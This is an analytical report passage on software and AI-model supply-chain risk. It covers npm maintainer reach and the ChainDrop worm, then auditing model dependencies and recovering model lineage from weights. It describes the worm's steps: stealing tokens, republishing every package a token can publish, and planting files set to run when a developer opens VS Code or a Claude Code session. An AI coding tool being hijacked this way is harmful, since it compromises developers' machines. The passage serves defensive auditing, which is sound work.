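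The attack of 8 September 2025 seems to be the strongest evidence for maintainer reach as a measure of risk. According to TechNadu's *18 Popular Packages Compromised*, the attacker sent developers fake npm emails from the domain npmjs.help and hijacked at least 18 packages, including debug and chalk. Eriksen's *We Got Lucky* identifies the deceived maintainer as Josh Junon, who maintains some of the most widely used packages on npm. His account gave access to packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads, so an auditor who ranked accounts by the combined reach of their packages would have had good reason to worry about it.

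Attackers also hijack packages with fewer downloads. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* links to a report on compromised Red Hat packages with over 80,000 downloads in one week. Keyv, the package where ChainDrop began, has about 1,900 times as many. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) identified a coordinated compromise of the packages that the AsyncAPI project publishes under its own name on npm. In such cases the attacker gets a whole organization's packages, so the reach of any single package is a poor guide to the possible damage.

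An attacker can also give a new package wide reach. The package that carried the trojan in the axios attack was less than a day old, so a dependency graph from the previous week wouldn't have contained it. Once the hijacked axios release listed it as a dependency, it reached everything that would install that release. An auditor who screens dependencies by their past reach will miss a package like this one, and so has to look at what each new release adds.

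He and colleagues distinguish the damage an attack would do from the chance that it happens. In their simulation, compromising one of the 1,000 packages with the highest impact affects 1.93% of npm downloads on average. At the 2024 rate of about 12 billion downloads a day, that is over 230 million a day. This estimate assumes that the attacker picks at random from those 1,000, and they say they don't know how real attackers choose. They also simulated attacks on random maintained packages and on packages with very few core maintainers, and their conclusions about defence largely held.

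The measures predict inherited bugs better than they predict attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.495 between the number of packages a package trusts and the number of known vulnerabilities affecting it. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, since each added dependency is another chance to include a flawed one. Bugs spread only through dependencies, when someone installs the flawed package, whereas an attacker can choose where to start and has other ways to spread.

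### Sole maintainers

About half of the 13,000 npm packages with over a million monthly downloads have a single maintainer, according to a count by Open Source Security (2025) based on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. In the same count, more than 4 million npm packages have one maintainer, and they belong to about 900,000 people. Across all languages, about 7 million of the 7.8 million projects with maintainers listed in the catalogue have only one.

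By these figures, having a single maintainer is a weak predictor of attack. If attackers ignored the number of maintainers, about half of the popular packages they hijacked would still have just one. An auditor who flags every popular package with one maintainer will include many that are later hijacked, along with thousands that never are.

Counts of sole maintainers among npm's most downloaded packages disagree. Open Source Security found that one of the ten packages with over a billion monthly downloads had a sole maintainer, while Commit's *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026) reports that seven of the ten most downloaded did. The counts date from different years and may not cover the same ten packages, and a maintainer can add or remove others at any time.

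Commit also states that 47% of all npm traffic, or 7.2 billion downloads a week, goes through packages with one maintainer. That can't be right as worded, because at 12 billion downloads a day npm serves about 84 billion a week, and 7.2 billion is less than 9% of that. The 47% is probably a share of the 100 packages that Commit examined.

Having one maintainer does explain some incidents. Marak Squires, the only maintainer of colors.js, published a version containing an infinite loop, and on the same day he removed most of the functions from another of his packages, faker.js. Boot.dev puts weekly downloads at over 20 million for colors.js and close to 3 million for faker.js. Squires already had publishing access, and no colleague had to approve the release. Overwork can also matter. According to He et al., the 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool outside npm, focused on a project with a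 single overworked maintainer.

It explains account theft less well, since every extra maintainer is another account to steal. The worms compromised packages maintained by companies as well as by lone developers.

### The ChainDrop worm

Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next), reached npm in September 2025, six days after the attack on debug and chalk. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how it spread through compromised maintainer accounts and stole several kinds of credentials, including npm tokens. TechRadar reports that people claiming to belong to the group TeamPCP released the worm's source code in May 2026, and several variants followed.

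One of these spread through hundreds of packages, many of them tied to the AntV charting libraries. On 19 May npm responded by cancelling every token that could publish without a second login factor, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Maintainers whose automated releases stopped working had to replace their tokens. Less than three months later, ChainDrop was searching its victims' machines for the same kind of token.

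ChainDrop began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a library for storing data under keys. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, and Microsoft describe how it worked:

1. The attacker gained access to the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and added malicious files to the project. They then triggered its normal release workflow, which published keyv 6.0.0 with valid provenance, a signed record of where a release was built.
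2. When someone installed that version, an install script searched the machine for npm, GitHub and cloud credentials. On build servers it also searched the memory of running jobs.
3. If the worm found a usable npm token, it listed every package that the token's owner could publish.
4. It downloaded the latest release of each, added itself, raised the patch number by one and published the result.
5. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim.

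Step 4 takes advantage of npm's usual caret range, which accepts new patch releases. The first malicious release, keyv 6.0.0, couldn't spread this way because a range such as `^5.6.0`, based on the previous version, doesn't accept it. It was also the latest version for only about 100 minutes, so keyv's 154 million weekly downloads greatly overstate how many machines it infected. Two other packages by the same maintainer, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, have almost as many downloads, and their malicious versions were patch releases that existing ranges would accept.

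Sources give different totals for the infected packages. Likhith counts 444 packages and 2,212 versions, all published between 09:35 and 13:20 UTC. Integrity360 gives 452 packages and 2,251 versions, which looks like the same count taken slightly later. CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), from the Swedish government's incident response team, gives a total of over 400, as do Microsoft and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

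TechRadar's headline figure of over 1,300 packages is wrong because it counts versions. The article quotes the security company Aikido as finding at least 868 packages across 1,381 versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly gives 1,300 as the number of versions.

Aikido still lists 868 packages to Likhith's 444. Aikido's list has fewer versions, though, so it can't simply be a longer version of Likhith's. Likhith explains that the worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so the two may have counted versions differently, but that wouldn't explain the extra packages. The safest description is "more than 400" packages, and the true number may be much higher, since Likhith warns that his list is probably incomplete.

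Eleven of Likhith's 444 packages came from the keyv maintainer's own projects, and together they had 515 million downloads a week, or about 2.2 billion a month. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives two billion a month for all the infected packages, so the other 433, which the worm infected by itself, add very little. Many of those 433 belong to companies that publish their own design components and programming tools on npm. Six organization names cover 385 of them, led by ServiceTitan with 141.

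Reach and downloads thus fit the start of the attack far better than its spread. keyv's downloads made its maintainer an attractive target, although nobody has shown that the attacker chose him for that reason. A count of direct dependents would have shown keyv's importance less clearly. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 1,703 packages that use keyv, a modest number for a package with 154 million weekly downloads. That figure apparently counts only direct dependents, so it isn't comparable to event-stream's 5,466, which includes indirect ones.

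### Why the worm outran the dependency graph

The six-package example from the previous section shows how a worm can infect packages that don't depend on the one where it started. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cy and Dee each install their own packages' dependencies on a computer that also holds their npm token. An attacker puts a worm into `col`, which has a reach of only 2 (`log` and `b`).

Ben installs `col` because he works on `log`. The worm takes his token, which can publish both `log` and `web`, and infects both packages. Dee installs `col` indirectly through `b`, and the worm uses her token to infect `a` and `b`. `web` and `a` are infected even though neither depends on `col`. Only `pad` is not infected, because it has no dependencies and Ana installs nothing that could infect her.

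The same procedure works for any registry. Let $W_0$ contain the first malicious package, let $M(q)$ be the accounts that can publish package $q$, as before, and let $I(m)$ be all the packages installed on machines that hold credentials for account $m$. After each round of infection,

$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{\,q : \text{some } m \in M(q) \text{ has } I(m) \cap W_k \neq \emptyset\,\}.$$

The infection stops when a round adds nothing new. The result is a worst case because it assumes that every maintainer installs the malicious version and every stolen credential works without a second factor.

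Dependencies still matter in this calculation because they determine much of what people install. A worm that started in `a` would not spread, since no other maintainer in the example installs it. But each round also has a second step, in which the worm moves from an account to everything that account can publish, whether or not those packages depend on each other. Maintainer reach counts this step only for the first stolen account. It omits the accounts the worm steals later, through which ChainDrop spread from one developer's eleven packages to 433 belonging to other people.

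Elastic reports that at this step the worm infected every other package the maintainer had the right to publish, and Microsoft notes that a single stolen token is enough for that. The first infected package from outside the keyv projects appeared three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. The worm then infected one organization's packages after another's, using each organization's own credentials. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, finds the same loop in the earlier Shai-Hulud variants and in a later attack on Tensorlake.

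The registry publishes each package's dependencies and maintainers, but nothing about $I(m)$. A maintainer may install an infected tool for a project unrelated to the packages they publish. A build server may hold a token for a whole company's packages while installing hundreds of dependencies for one of them. A worm can therefore be much more likely to reach one package than another with the same position in the dependency graph.

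ChainDrop also used GitHub credentials to write files into other repositories. The files were set to run when a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code or started a session of Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Unit 42 found that only the VS Code method worked in the sample it examined. Someone infected this way did not need to have installed any npm package, so no dependency graph could include the link.

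Attackers compromised Keyv itself through GitHub access, which npm's list of maintainers doesn't cover. Zimmermann and colleagues had warned that their counts of maintainers gave only a lower bound on the risk, because people who can change a project's source code also influence what it publishes. Unit 42 found another routine in the worm that would run only inside the release workflow of the JavaScript client for the OpenSearch search engine. It would have published through that workflow without an npm token. Unit 42 never saw the routine run, but whoever wrote it had chosen the target by studying how that project makes its releases.

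npm now uses a measure of importance to decide which accounts get extra protection. Since June 2026, GitHub explains, a "high-impact" account can't make changes for 72 hours after someone alters its email address or uses a recovery code. This gives a maintainer such as Junon time to react if a phisher tries to lock him out. It does nothing against a worm that finds a working token, because the worm needs neither a new email address nor a recovery code.

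An organization can work out $I(m)$ for its own accounts by listing which of its computers and build servers hold publishing credentials and what each one installs. It can't do this for outside maintainers, so it has to assume that any of their accounts able to change its software could be stolen, including one whose packages have almost no reach.

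## Drawing the dependency graph of a deployed model

To tell whose stolen account would endanger an AI system, an organization has to know what the system loads. Models have no lock file, so an auditor has to list these dependencies by reading code and watching the system start. The result is a graph like npm's, but its arrows need labels because one model can depend on another in ways that carry quite different risks.

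### Taking the inventory

The inventory has four steps:

1. Find every model name in the source code, configuration files, environment variables, start-up commands and container build files.
2. Resolve each name to a hub, a repository and the exact commit in use.
3. List the repository's files at that commit, with their hashes, and mark the ones the loader reads.
4. List the packages installed on the machine that runs the system, with their versions.

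Step 1 takes the most work. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for 355 signatures from 26 Python libraries, each pairing an import line with a function that loads a model. A manual check of 383 matching files found 73 false alarms (19%). Some were in comments, demonstration files or copies of other people's packages. Others were unrelated functions with a similar name, such as `load()` from a library that reads JSON files.

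Missed models do more harm to an audit than false alarms, and they are easy to miss because developers often keep a model's name away from the call that loads it:

```python
BASE = "lab/base"

def get_model(path=None):
    if path is None:
        path = snapshot_download(BASE)
    return AutoModel.from_pretrained(path)
```

A search for names inside the brackets of `from_pretrained` misses a model whose name first passes through a variable, a condition and a download function. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found all of these routes in 817 projects that refer to models flagged by a security scanner. Banyongrakkul and colleagues wrote a program that follows names through variables and branches. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than an earlier tool and found 64% more files that load models.

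Searching the code can't resolve a model name that is passed on the command line or assembled at runtime. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, discarded repositories whose model names they couldn't determine, which is reasonable in a survey but not in an audit. An auditor can instead start the system on a clean machine with an empty model cache and record every repository it requests. Nguyen and colleagues found that many frameworks end up calling the same few download functions, such as `hf_hub_download`, so logging calls to those functions covers most of the frameworks.

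A log of one start-up still misses models on branches that the program didn't take, and models that somebody copied into the container image beforehand. The auditor therefore needs the code search, the log and a search of the disk for weight files.

In step 2, a name alone may not identify a repository. Yasmin and colleagues note that configuration files rarely specify which hub a model comes from. The BERT name in their example doesn't include an owner, and Hugging Face redirects it to an account called `google-bert`. If the Hugging Face library downloaded the model, the cache folder's name contains the commit. The auditor can hash a loose weight file and compare the result with the hashes shown on the hub. A model behind a company's API has no repository to resolve, so the entry contains only the provider, the model name and any version label the provider offers.

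Step 4 should start from the deployed environment, not the project's requirements file, which usually names only direct dependencies. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports that the average PyPI package has 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies. The second figure counts a package again each time it appears in the tree, so it isn't comparable with the 80 trusted packages that Zimmermann and colleagues reported for npm. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it resolved to 11,508 packages. That stack also collects data and trains models, so a system that only runs a finished model should need far fewer.

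The inventory covers what the system itself uses. To trace dependencies further upstream, Wang and colleagues looked up each model's base models and training datasets in the hub's metadata, then repeated the lookup for each base model until nothing new appeared. Their search began with code on GitHub and ended with 12,180 repositories, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. This method can find only the base models and datasets that somebody has recorded.

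### How projects name, pin and update models

Of the 401 projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined, 236 (58.9%) named their models only in source code. The 85 that named every model outside the code mostly did so in a README or other documentation, which no installer reads. At most 23 projects (6%) had a full list in their configuration files. Projects with several models, where an auditor most needs a complete record, were less likely to document them all than projects with one (13.5% against 29.5%).

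Many of these models are alternatives to one another. Of the 208 projects with several models, 149 included some that a user could swap, for instance by choosing a larger or smaller version in the settings. An auditor has to find out which one the deployed system uses, or list them all if operators can switch.

Only 47 of the 401 projects (12%) specified a model version, and some of those may not have pinned the model to fixed files. The `revision` argument in `from_pretrained` accepts a branch or tag as well as a commit, and a repository's owner can move a branch or tag to different files. The code dates from February 2024, so habits may have improved since. Nguyen and colleagues, whose data are from 2026, found no recurring pattern in which a project checked a model's hash or origin before loading it. However, they looked only at projects that refer to flagged models, whose developers may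 be less careful than most.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied how the models in a project change over time, using 310 projects with regular releases. Between one release and the next, models changed 14.4% of the time and libraries 38.1%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that models are the more stable dependency. The library figure includes version updates, which make up 39% of all library changes. The model figure comes from comparing the names in the code, so it measures how often developers choose different models and misses cases where a maintainer replaces the weights behind an unpinned name.

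Developers rarely remove models. Additions made up 88.6% of the 1,426 model changes, although this includes new calls to a model the project already used. About a third of the changes with a stated reason involved testing, such as adding a model to check that a tokenizer handled a new language. An inventory should list test models separately from those in production, much as an npm audit separates development dependencies. Release notes are a poor substitute for reading the code, because developers documented only 38% of model changes, mostly in commit messages and pull requests.

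### Labelling the arrows

Each arrow runs from an item to something it depends on, as in the npm graph. Five labels cover most of what an audit needs:

- *Loads*: reads the other item's weights, configuration or tokenizer at start-up.
- *Runs*: executes the other item's code, which may be a package or remote code.
- *Derived from*: has weights that began as the other model's weights, before fine-tuning, merging or quantization.
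- *Converted by*: has files that somebody rewrote with this tool.
- *Trained on output of*: learned from text, labels or scores that the other model produced.

Researchers have used "supply chain" for graphs with almost nothing in common. Every node in Hu and colleagues' graph is a software package. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) includes models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and APIs, but no packages. Neither graph would show an operator everything that could change a running system.

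Hong and colleagues use the most detailed labels, covering 13 kinds of dependency. For example, they separate models that write training data from models that only filter it and models that check another model's output during use. They also label each dependency as static if the source was used once, or dynamic if the product relies on it in real time. Their arrows point the other way, from the source to the product, which matters to an auditor who borrows one of their maps.

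Tracing 15 families of models by hand yielded 1,161 items and 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3 alone has 681 items, partly because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and methods. A secretive developer's model could depend on just as much and have a much smaller map.

A small invented system shows why the labels matter. An application called `helpdesk` answers customers with a chat model and finds relevant documents with a search model. The chat model is an adapter, `ann/tone`, on top of `lab/base`. The search model is a GGUF copy that Quinn made from a university's original. None of these dependencies is pinned to a specific version.

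| Arrow | Label | Can an upstream update reach `helpdesk`? |
|---|---|---|
| `helpdesk` → `transformers` | runs | Yes, at the next install |
| `helpdesk` → `llama.cpp` | runs | Yes, at the next install |
| `helpdesk` → `ann/tone` | loads | Yes, at the next download |
| `ann/tone` → `lab/base` | loads | Yes, at the next download |
| `lab/base` → `lab/teacher` | trained on output of | Only if the lab retrains `lab/base` |
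| `helpdesk` → `quinn/search-gguf` | loads | Yes, at the next download |
| `quinn/search-gguf` → `uni/search` | derived from | Only if Quinn makes a new copy |
| `quinn/search-gguf` → conversion script | converted by | Only if Quinn makes a new copy |

Without labels, `helpdesk` has eight implicitly trusted items. An attacker who took over any one of five of them could change the running system directly. With the other three, the attacker would have to wait for the lab or Quinn to repeat a finished job. Those three still matter because `lab/teacher` may have passed on its mistakes and a faulty script may have damaged the weights. A single count of eight mixes the risk of a future attack with the risk of a past error. An auditor can reduce the first by pinning and by watching accounts, but the second requires testing the model.

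For a malicious update to spread through a model graph, therefore, every arrow on the path must be a *loads* or *runs* arrow, and the last arrow must accept new releases, as in npm. The npm condition still applies to adapters. If `helpdesk` pins `ann/tone` to a commit but nothing fixes the version of `lab/base`, the lab can still change most of the weights that `helpdesk` uses.

### Live dependencies and fixed derivations

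An upstream item is a live dependency if its maintainer can change what the system runs at its next download or install. A fixed derivation is a copy of a model's weights that later changes to the original don't affect. One popular model on Hugging Face, which Nguyen and colleagues call `distilbert-student`, has many of both. It classifies text as positive or negative, and a scanner flagged it because its pickle file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found its name in 449 GitHub repositories and in 82 Spaces, which are small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. It also had 24 fine-tuned derivatives.

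Suppose one of those repositories belongs to a shop that uses the model to sort customer reviews and loads it by name alone. The shop has a live dependency, so if someone steals the model owner's account and uploads different weights, the shop's program will fetch them the next time it checks for updates.

Now suppose another company fine-tuned the model last year and published the result under its own account. This is a fixed derivation, so tonight's upload doesn't change it. If the owner corrects a fault in the original, the company's model keeps whatever it inherited until somebody retrains it.

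Adding the 449 repositories, 82 Spaces and 24 derivatives gives a reach of 555, but an auditor can't tell from this total how many projects a stolen account or a fault learned in training would affect. A stolen account threatens at most the repositories and Spaces, and not all of those, since some projects may have pinned the model or only mention it in a test. A fault learned in training could be in all three groups.

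A label can also change. A program that has saved a copy of the weights and never checks for a new one has no live dependency on the hub, but it gains one if a developer deletes the copy and lets the program download the model again. A model behind an API is always a live dependency unless the provider offers fixed versions and keeps them available. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

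### Where hubs differ from registries

Most of these complications come from differences between a model hub and a package registry:

| | npm | Hugging Face Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | `package.json` lists them and npm installs them | No file has to list them |
| Parentage | Not a separate question | The uploader may name a base model or leave it out |
| Upstream content | npm fetches it at install | Most derivatives contain their own copy |
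| Published versions | Nobody can replace the files of an existing version | The main branch can change at any time |
| Contents | Code that a reviewer can read | Mostly numbers that a reviewer can't interpret |
| Copies elsewhere | Mirrors normally follow the registry | Separate uploads that nobody has to update |

The first two rows affect how far an auditor can trust the graph. npm's dependency records are fairly complete because the installer relies on them. If a package has an undeclared dependency, it fails on a clean machine and someone reports the problem. A hub's records of parentage depend on developers choosing to name the base model, since a fine-tuned model works perfectly even if they forget.

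The missing list also lets parts become incompatible without warning. Cesarano and Monperrus describe several couplings that nobody declares and no installer enforces. An adapter fits one version of its base model. A search index stores documents as lists of numbers computed by one model, and a different model's numbers won't match them. If `quinn/search-gguf` changes, `helpdesk` may keep running but find the wrong documents. An npm package can at least state which versions it accepts, so that npm refuses or warns about a bad combination.

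Repositories on the hub keep changing after release. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes commits that alter configuration files, including the maximum length of text a model accepts, and commits that revise the licence or base model information. An auditor should therefore save the metadata along with the commit identifier, since the base model listed today may not be the one listed at deployment.

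One model can have several owners if its files are mirrored. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image-generating models from eight hubs, all advertised for uses that the hubs prohibit or restrict. Of these, 40.76% had mirrors on other hubs, and 11.99% were still available after the original hub banned them. Ordinary models probably have fewer copies, because nobody has to hide them from moderators. The graph should still identify a weight file by its hash as well as its name, because different people can replace identical files held under different accounts.

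### How far the analogy goes

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that open models have the same supply-chain problem as packages, and that attackers have already exploited it. An attacker can replace a model with malware, and a developer can train one with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned data. The slides for the paper, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, begin with a standard diagram of eight ways to attack open-source software, from unauthorized source code changes to the use of a compromised package. The next slide has the same eight points of attack, with "build" changed to "train" and "package registry" to "model hub".

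If the attacks are the same, some of the same defences should work here too. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers sign their models through Sigstore, a service already used to sign open-source software. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library that signs a model's whole folder this way, including the very large files that ordinary signing tools handle poorly. Users can then check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. This check would protect `helpdesk` against someone who could upload to Quinn's repository but couldn't sign as Quinn.

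Cesarano and Monperrus argue the opposite, that the mechanisms that secure ordinary software "do not transfer to AI systems". Nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights, so a hash can't show that a model came from the process its publisher describes. They also distinguish the software graph, whose arrows show what uses what, from the lineage graph of models and datasets, whose arrows show what was made from what. They treat the lineage graph as a record that the supply chain's software should keep but mostly doesn't, rather than as the supply chain itself.

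Yasmin and colleagues also think the graph means something different for models than for packages, because a package does what its code specifies, whereas a model's behaviour depends on how a project adapts it and what other models it works with. In about half of the projects they studied, models interacted with one another, for example when one turned images into features for another to classify. An arrow that means only "depends on" doesn't show the adaptation or the interactions.

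The objection about signatures is weaker than it looks because it applies to packages too. A signature proves who published something, not that it is safe, and the malicious keyv release had valid provenance. Models differ from packages in how a suspicious user can investigate them. Researchers could open the keyv package and read its install script, but a set of weights contains nothing comparable to read. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a dataset was or wasn't part of the training data, but these wouldn't show what the model had learned from it.

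The two camps mostly describe different arrows. *Loads* and *runs* arrows behave like npm dependencies. An auditor can trace them, pin them and count the accounts behind them, and Meiklejohn and colleagues make a convincing case for these arrows. The other three labels record how a model was made, and following them backwards identifies its ancestors but not the people who can change the system now. For `helpdesk`, npm's measures apply to five of the eight items. Auditing the other three requires evidence of where the weights came from and what happened to them on the way.

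## Tracing where the weights came from

An inventory lists the models `helpdesk` loads, but not how they were made. An auditor can look for that history in the tags that uploaders fill in, the weights themselves, and the papers and code that developers publish. Tags are the quickest of these to check, but they are also the easiest for uploaders to leave out.

### Family trees built from tags

Hugging Face lets an uploader name a model's parent in the `base_model` metadata field and say how the new model was derived from it, such as by fine-tuning or quantization. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree has 147 models and begins with a Granite 3.1 language model from IBM. That model has 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes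 have children, yet the tree spans five generations.

Most declared histories are shorter than that. The fine-tuning trees contain 191,072 parent-child links. Each child has only one parent in these trees, so the counts of longer paths show how many models have a declared grandparent (40,922) or great-grandparent (10,965). Almost four fifths of the fine-tunes have a declared parent but no declared grandparent. A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep, although Laufer and colleagues followed only the first parent listed for each merged model when measuring depth.

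Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started instead with 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. Of these, 2,008 listed their models, which gave 2,975 starting models. A crawler followed declared fine-tuning links from each one to its ancestors and descendants, bringing the total to 109,211 models. Of those, 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to just 161 base models. Most families go no deeper than two generations of fine-tunes, but the one that starts with c4ai-command-r-v01, a language model from Cohere, is 40 generations deep.

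The 90.1% is a share of the models the crawler could find. The crawler started from models used in applications and collected all their descendants, which brings in large families and misses small ones. A model never enters the data if no application lists it or any of its declared relatives. The same 98,436 models would be about half of the fine-tunes with a declared parent in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, and about 5% of all the models in it. These shares are rough because the two datasets don't match exactly, but they are far enough below 90.1% that the figure can't be taken as a fact about the whole hub.

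Relying on tags also distorts the trees. Suppose one developer fine-tunes model A into B, and another fine-tunes B into C. If B's owner leaves out the tag, B looks like an original and A appears to have no descendants. Missing tags make chains too short and the number of original models too high. The two studies agree that the deepest chains have about 40 steps, but both rely on the same tags, so neither confirms the other. Depth also doesn't show how many people were involved, because one developer who uploads 40 versions, each trained from the last, produces the same chain as 40 separate developers would.

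A family tree can also separate models that have a lot in common. Companies often release a model in several sizes. Laufer and colleagues treat each size as the start of its own family unless a tag connects the sizes, so two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 count as unrelated.

### How many parents are missing

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a named parent, which leaves more than 70% without one. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite the same group for a lower figure, saying that over 60% of models have no documented parentage, but Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for models with no documentation at all. Not all of the models without a named parent are missing links, because a model trained from scratch has no parent.

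The model card, the hub's usual documentation page, may not help trace a model's weights. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, many more than Horwitz and colleagues' figure implies, but a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have a card that contains the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Software can fill in some missing metadata from other files in the repository. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, noticed that `config.json` tends to change when somebody derives one model from another. General settings such as `temperature` often disappear, and settings for a particular task or for quantization appear. Using 317,133 language models, they trained classifiers on the names of these settings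 and on repository tags to predict missing licences and methods of derivation. Including the predictions raised the number of chains with known methods from 31,795 to 131,788.

Ajibode and colleagues take the links between models as given and predict only how each child model derives from its parent. An auditor can use a predicted label to decide what to check next, but should record it as a prediction.

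### Recovering a parent from the weights

A model's weights can reveal a parent model that nobody declared, because fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly. Two models trained from different random starting weights don't have this similarity, even if they share an architecture. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes an early use of weights to rebuild a family graph, with over 500 models and no labelled examples. Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, applies several published methods of this kind to a single model and compares it with 37 known base models.

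The program first matches the arrays of weights that play the same role in each model. It then reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large array. The array's role, layer and size determine where the blocks lie, so the program reads the same positions in two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, this requires downloading 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB for the full model.

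It then compares the two samples, $x$ and $y$, by their cosine:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the samples are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three weights in a base model are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.40. A light fine-tune with weights 0.21, −0.10 and 0.39 has a cosine of 0.9996 with the base model, while an unrelated model with weights −0.10, 0.30 and 0.13 has a cosine of 0.01. Real samples contain about half a million numbers per array, so a high cosine is very unlikely to occur by chance.

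Heavy further training can change the weights enough to lower their cosine similarity, so the program also compares statistics for whole layers. It calculates the standard deviation of each layer's weights, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last, and correlates the two models' curves. It makes two more comparisons, one of the small arrays that rescale signals between layers and one of the singular values of the large arrays, which measure how strongly an array stretches its inputs in different directions.

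These scores mean little unless they are compared with the scores of unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Unrelated models can have correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so 0.927 is high but much weaker evidence of derivation than if unrelated models scored near zero. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore print the range for unrelated pairs next to every score.

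A statistical model then turns the four comparisons into one probability. The program reports a relationship if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. It also reports a tie when two close relatives fit almost equally well, as can happen with Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) presents a method that may allow finer distinctions, by telling models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

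If the program can't make one of the comparisons, it fills in the average score for unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir say this keeps a missing signal from counting as evidence either way. In practice, it lowers the score of a true descendant. This suits their aim of avoiding false accusations but makes the program more likely to miss a model's real parent.

A match also doesn't show which model came first, because the cosine of $x$ and $y$ equals the cosine of $y$ and $x$. modelDNA avoids this problem by comparing models only with known bases. In other cases, an auditor needs release dates or a different method. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the fact that a child inherits its parent's close fit to the examples the parent trained on. A researcher can measure this fit from the probabilities the models assign to those examples, without seeing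 any weights. The method recovered directed trees on a benchmark of 25.

### Taking a merge apart

A merged model has several parents at once. Most merging methods set each of its weights to a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to one. Since modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, the samples have the same relationship:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

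where $y$ is the sample from the merged model, $x_i$ the sample from candidate parent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ that parent's share. The program finds the shares by least squares, meaning that it picks those with the smallest total squared difference between the two sides.

The parents of a merge usually come from the same base, so their weights are nearly identical and a direct fit can hardly tell them apart. Subtracting the base's sample, $x_0$, leaves only what each fine-tune changed. Because the shares add up to 1, the equation becomes

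$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i (x_i - x_0).$$

Suppose two weights are 10 and 10 in the base, 10.2 and 10 in parent A, 10 and 10.4 in parent B, and 10.15 and 10.1 in the merged model. Subtracting the base weights leaves 0.2 and 0 for A, 0 and 0.4 for B, and 0.15 and 0.1 for the merged model. A's share is therefore 0.75 and B's is 0.25.

Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes its two parents in proportions that vary by layer, and the shares recovered for its attention layers correlated at 0.999 with the published ones.

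A close fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge, since adding a second candidate always reduces the error a little. The program therefore measures how much of the best single parent's error the mixture removes, and reports a merge only if this is at least 30%. An ordinary fine-tune with an irrelevant second candidate reaches about 25%. NeuralPipe passes at 78%, but Monarch-7B reaches 21.9%, so the program labels it ambiguous even though it recovered the shares correctly.

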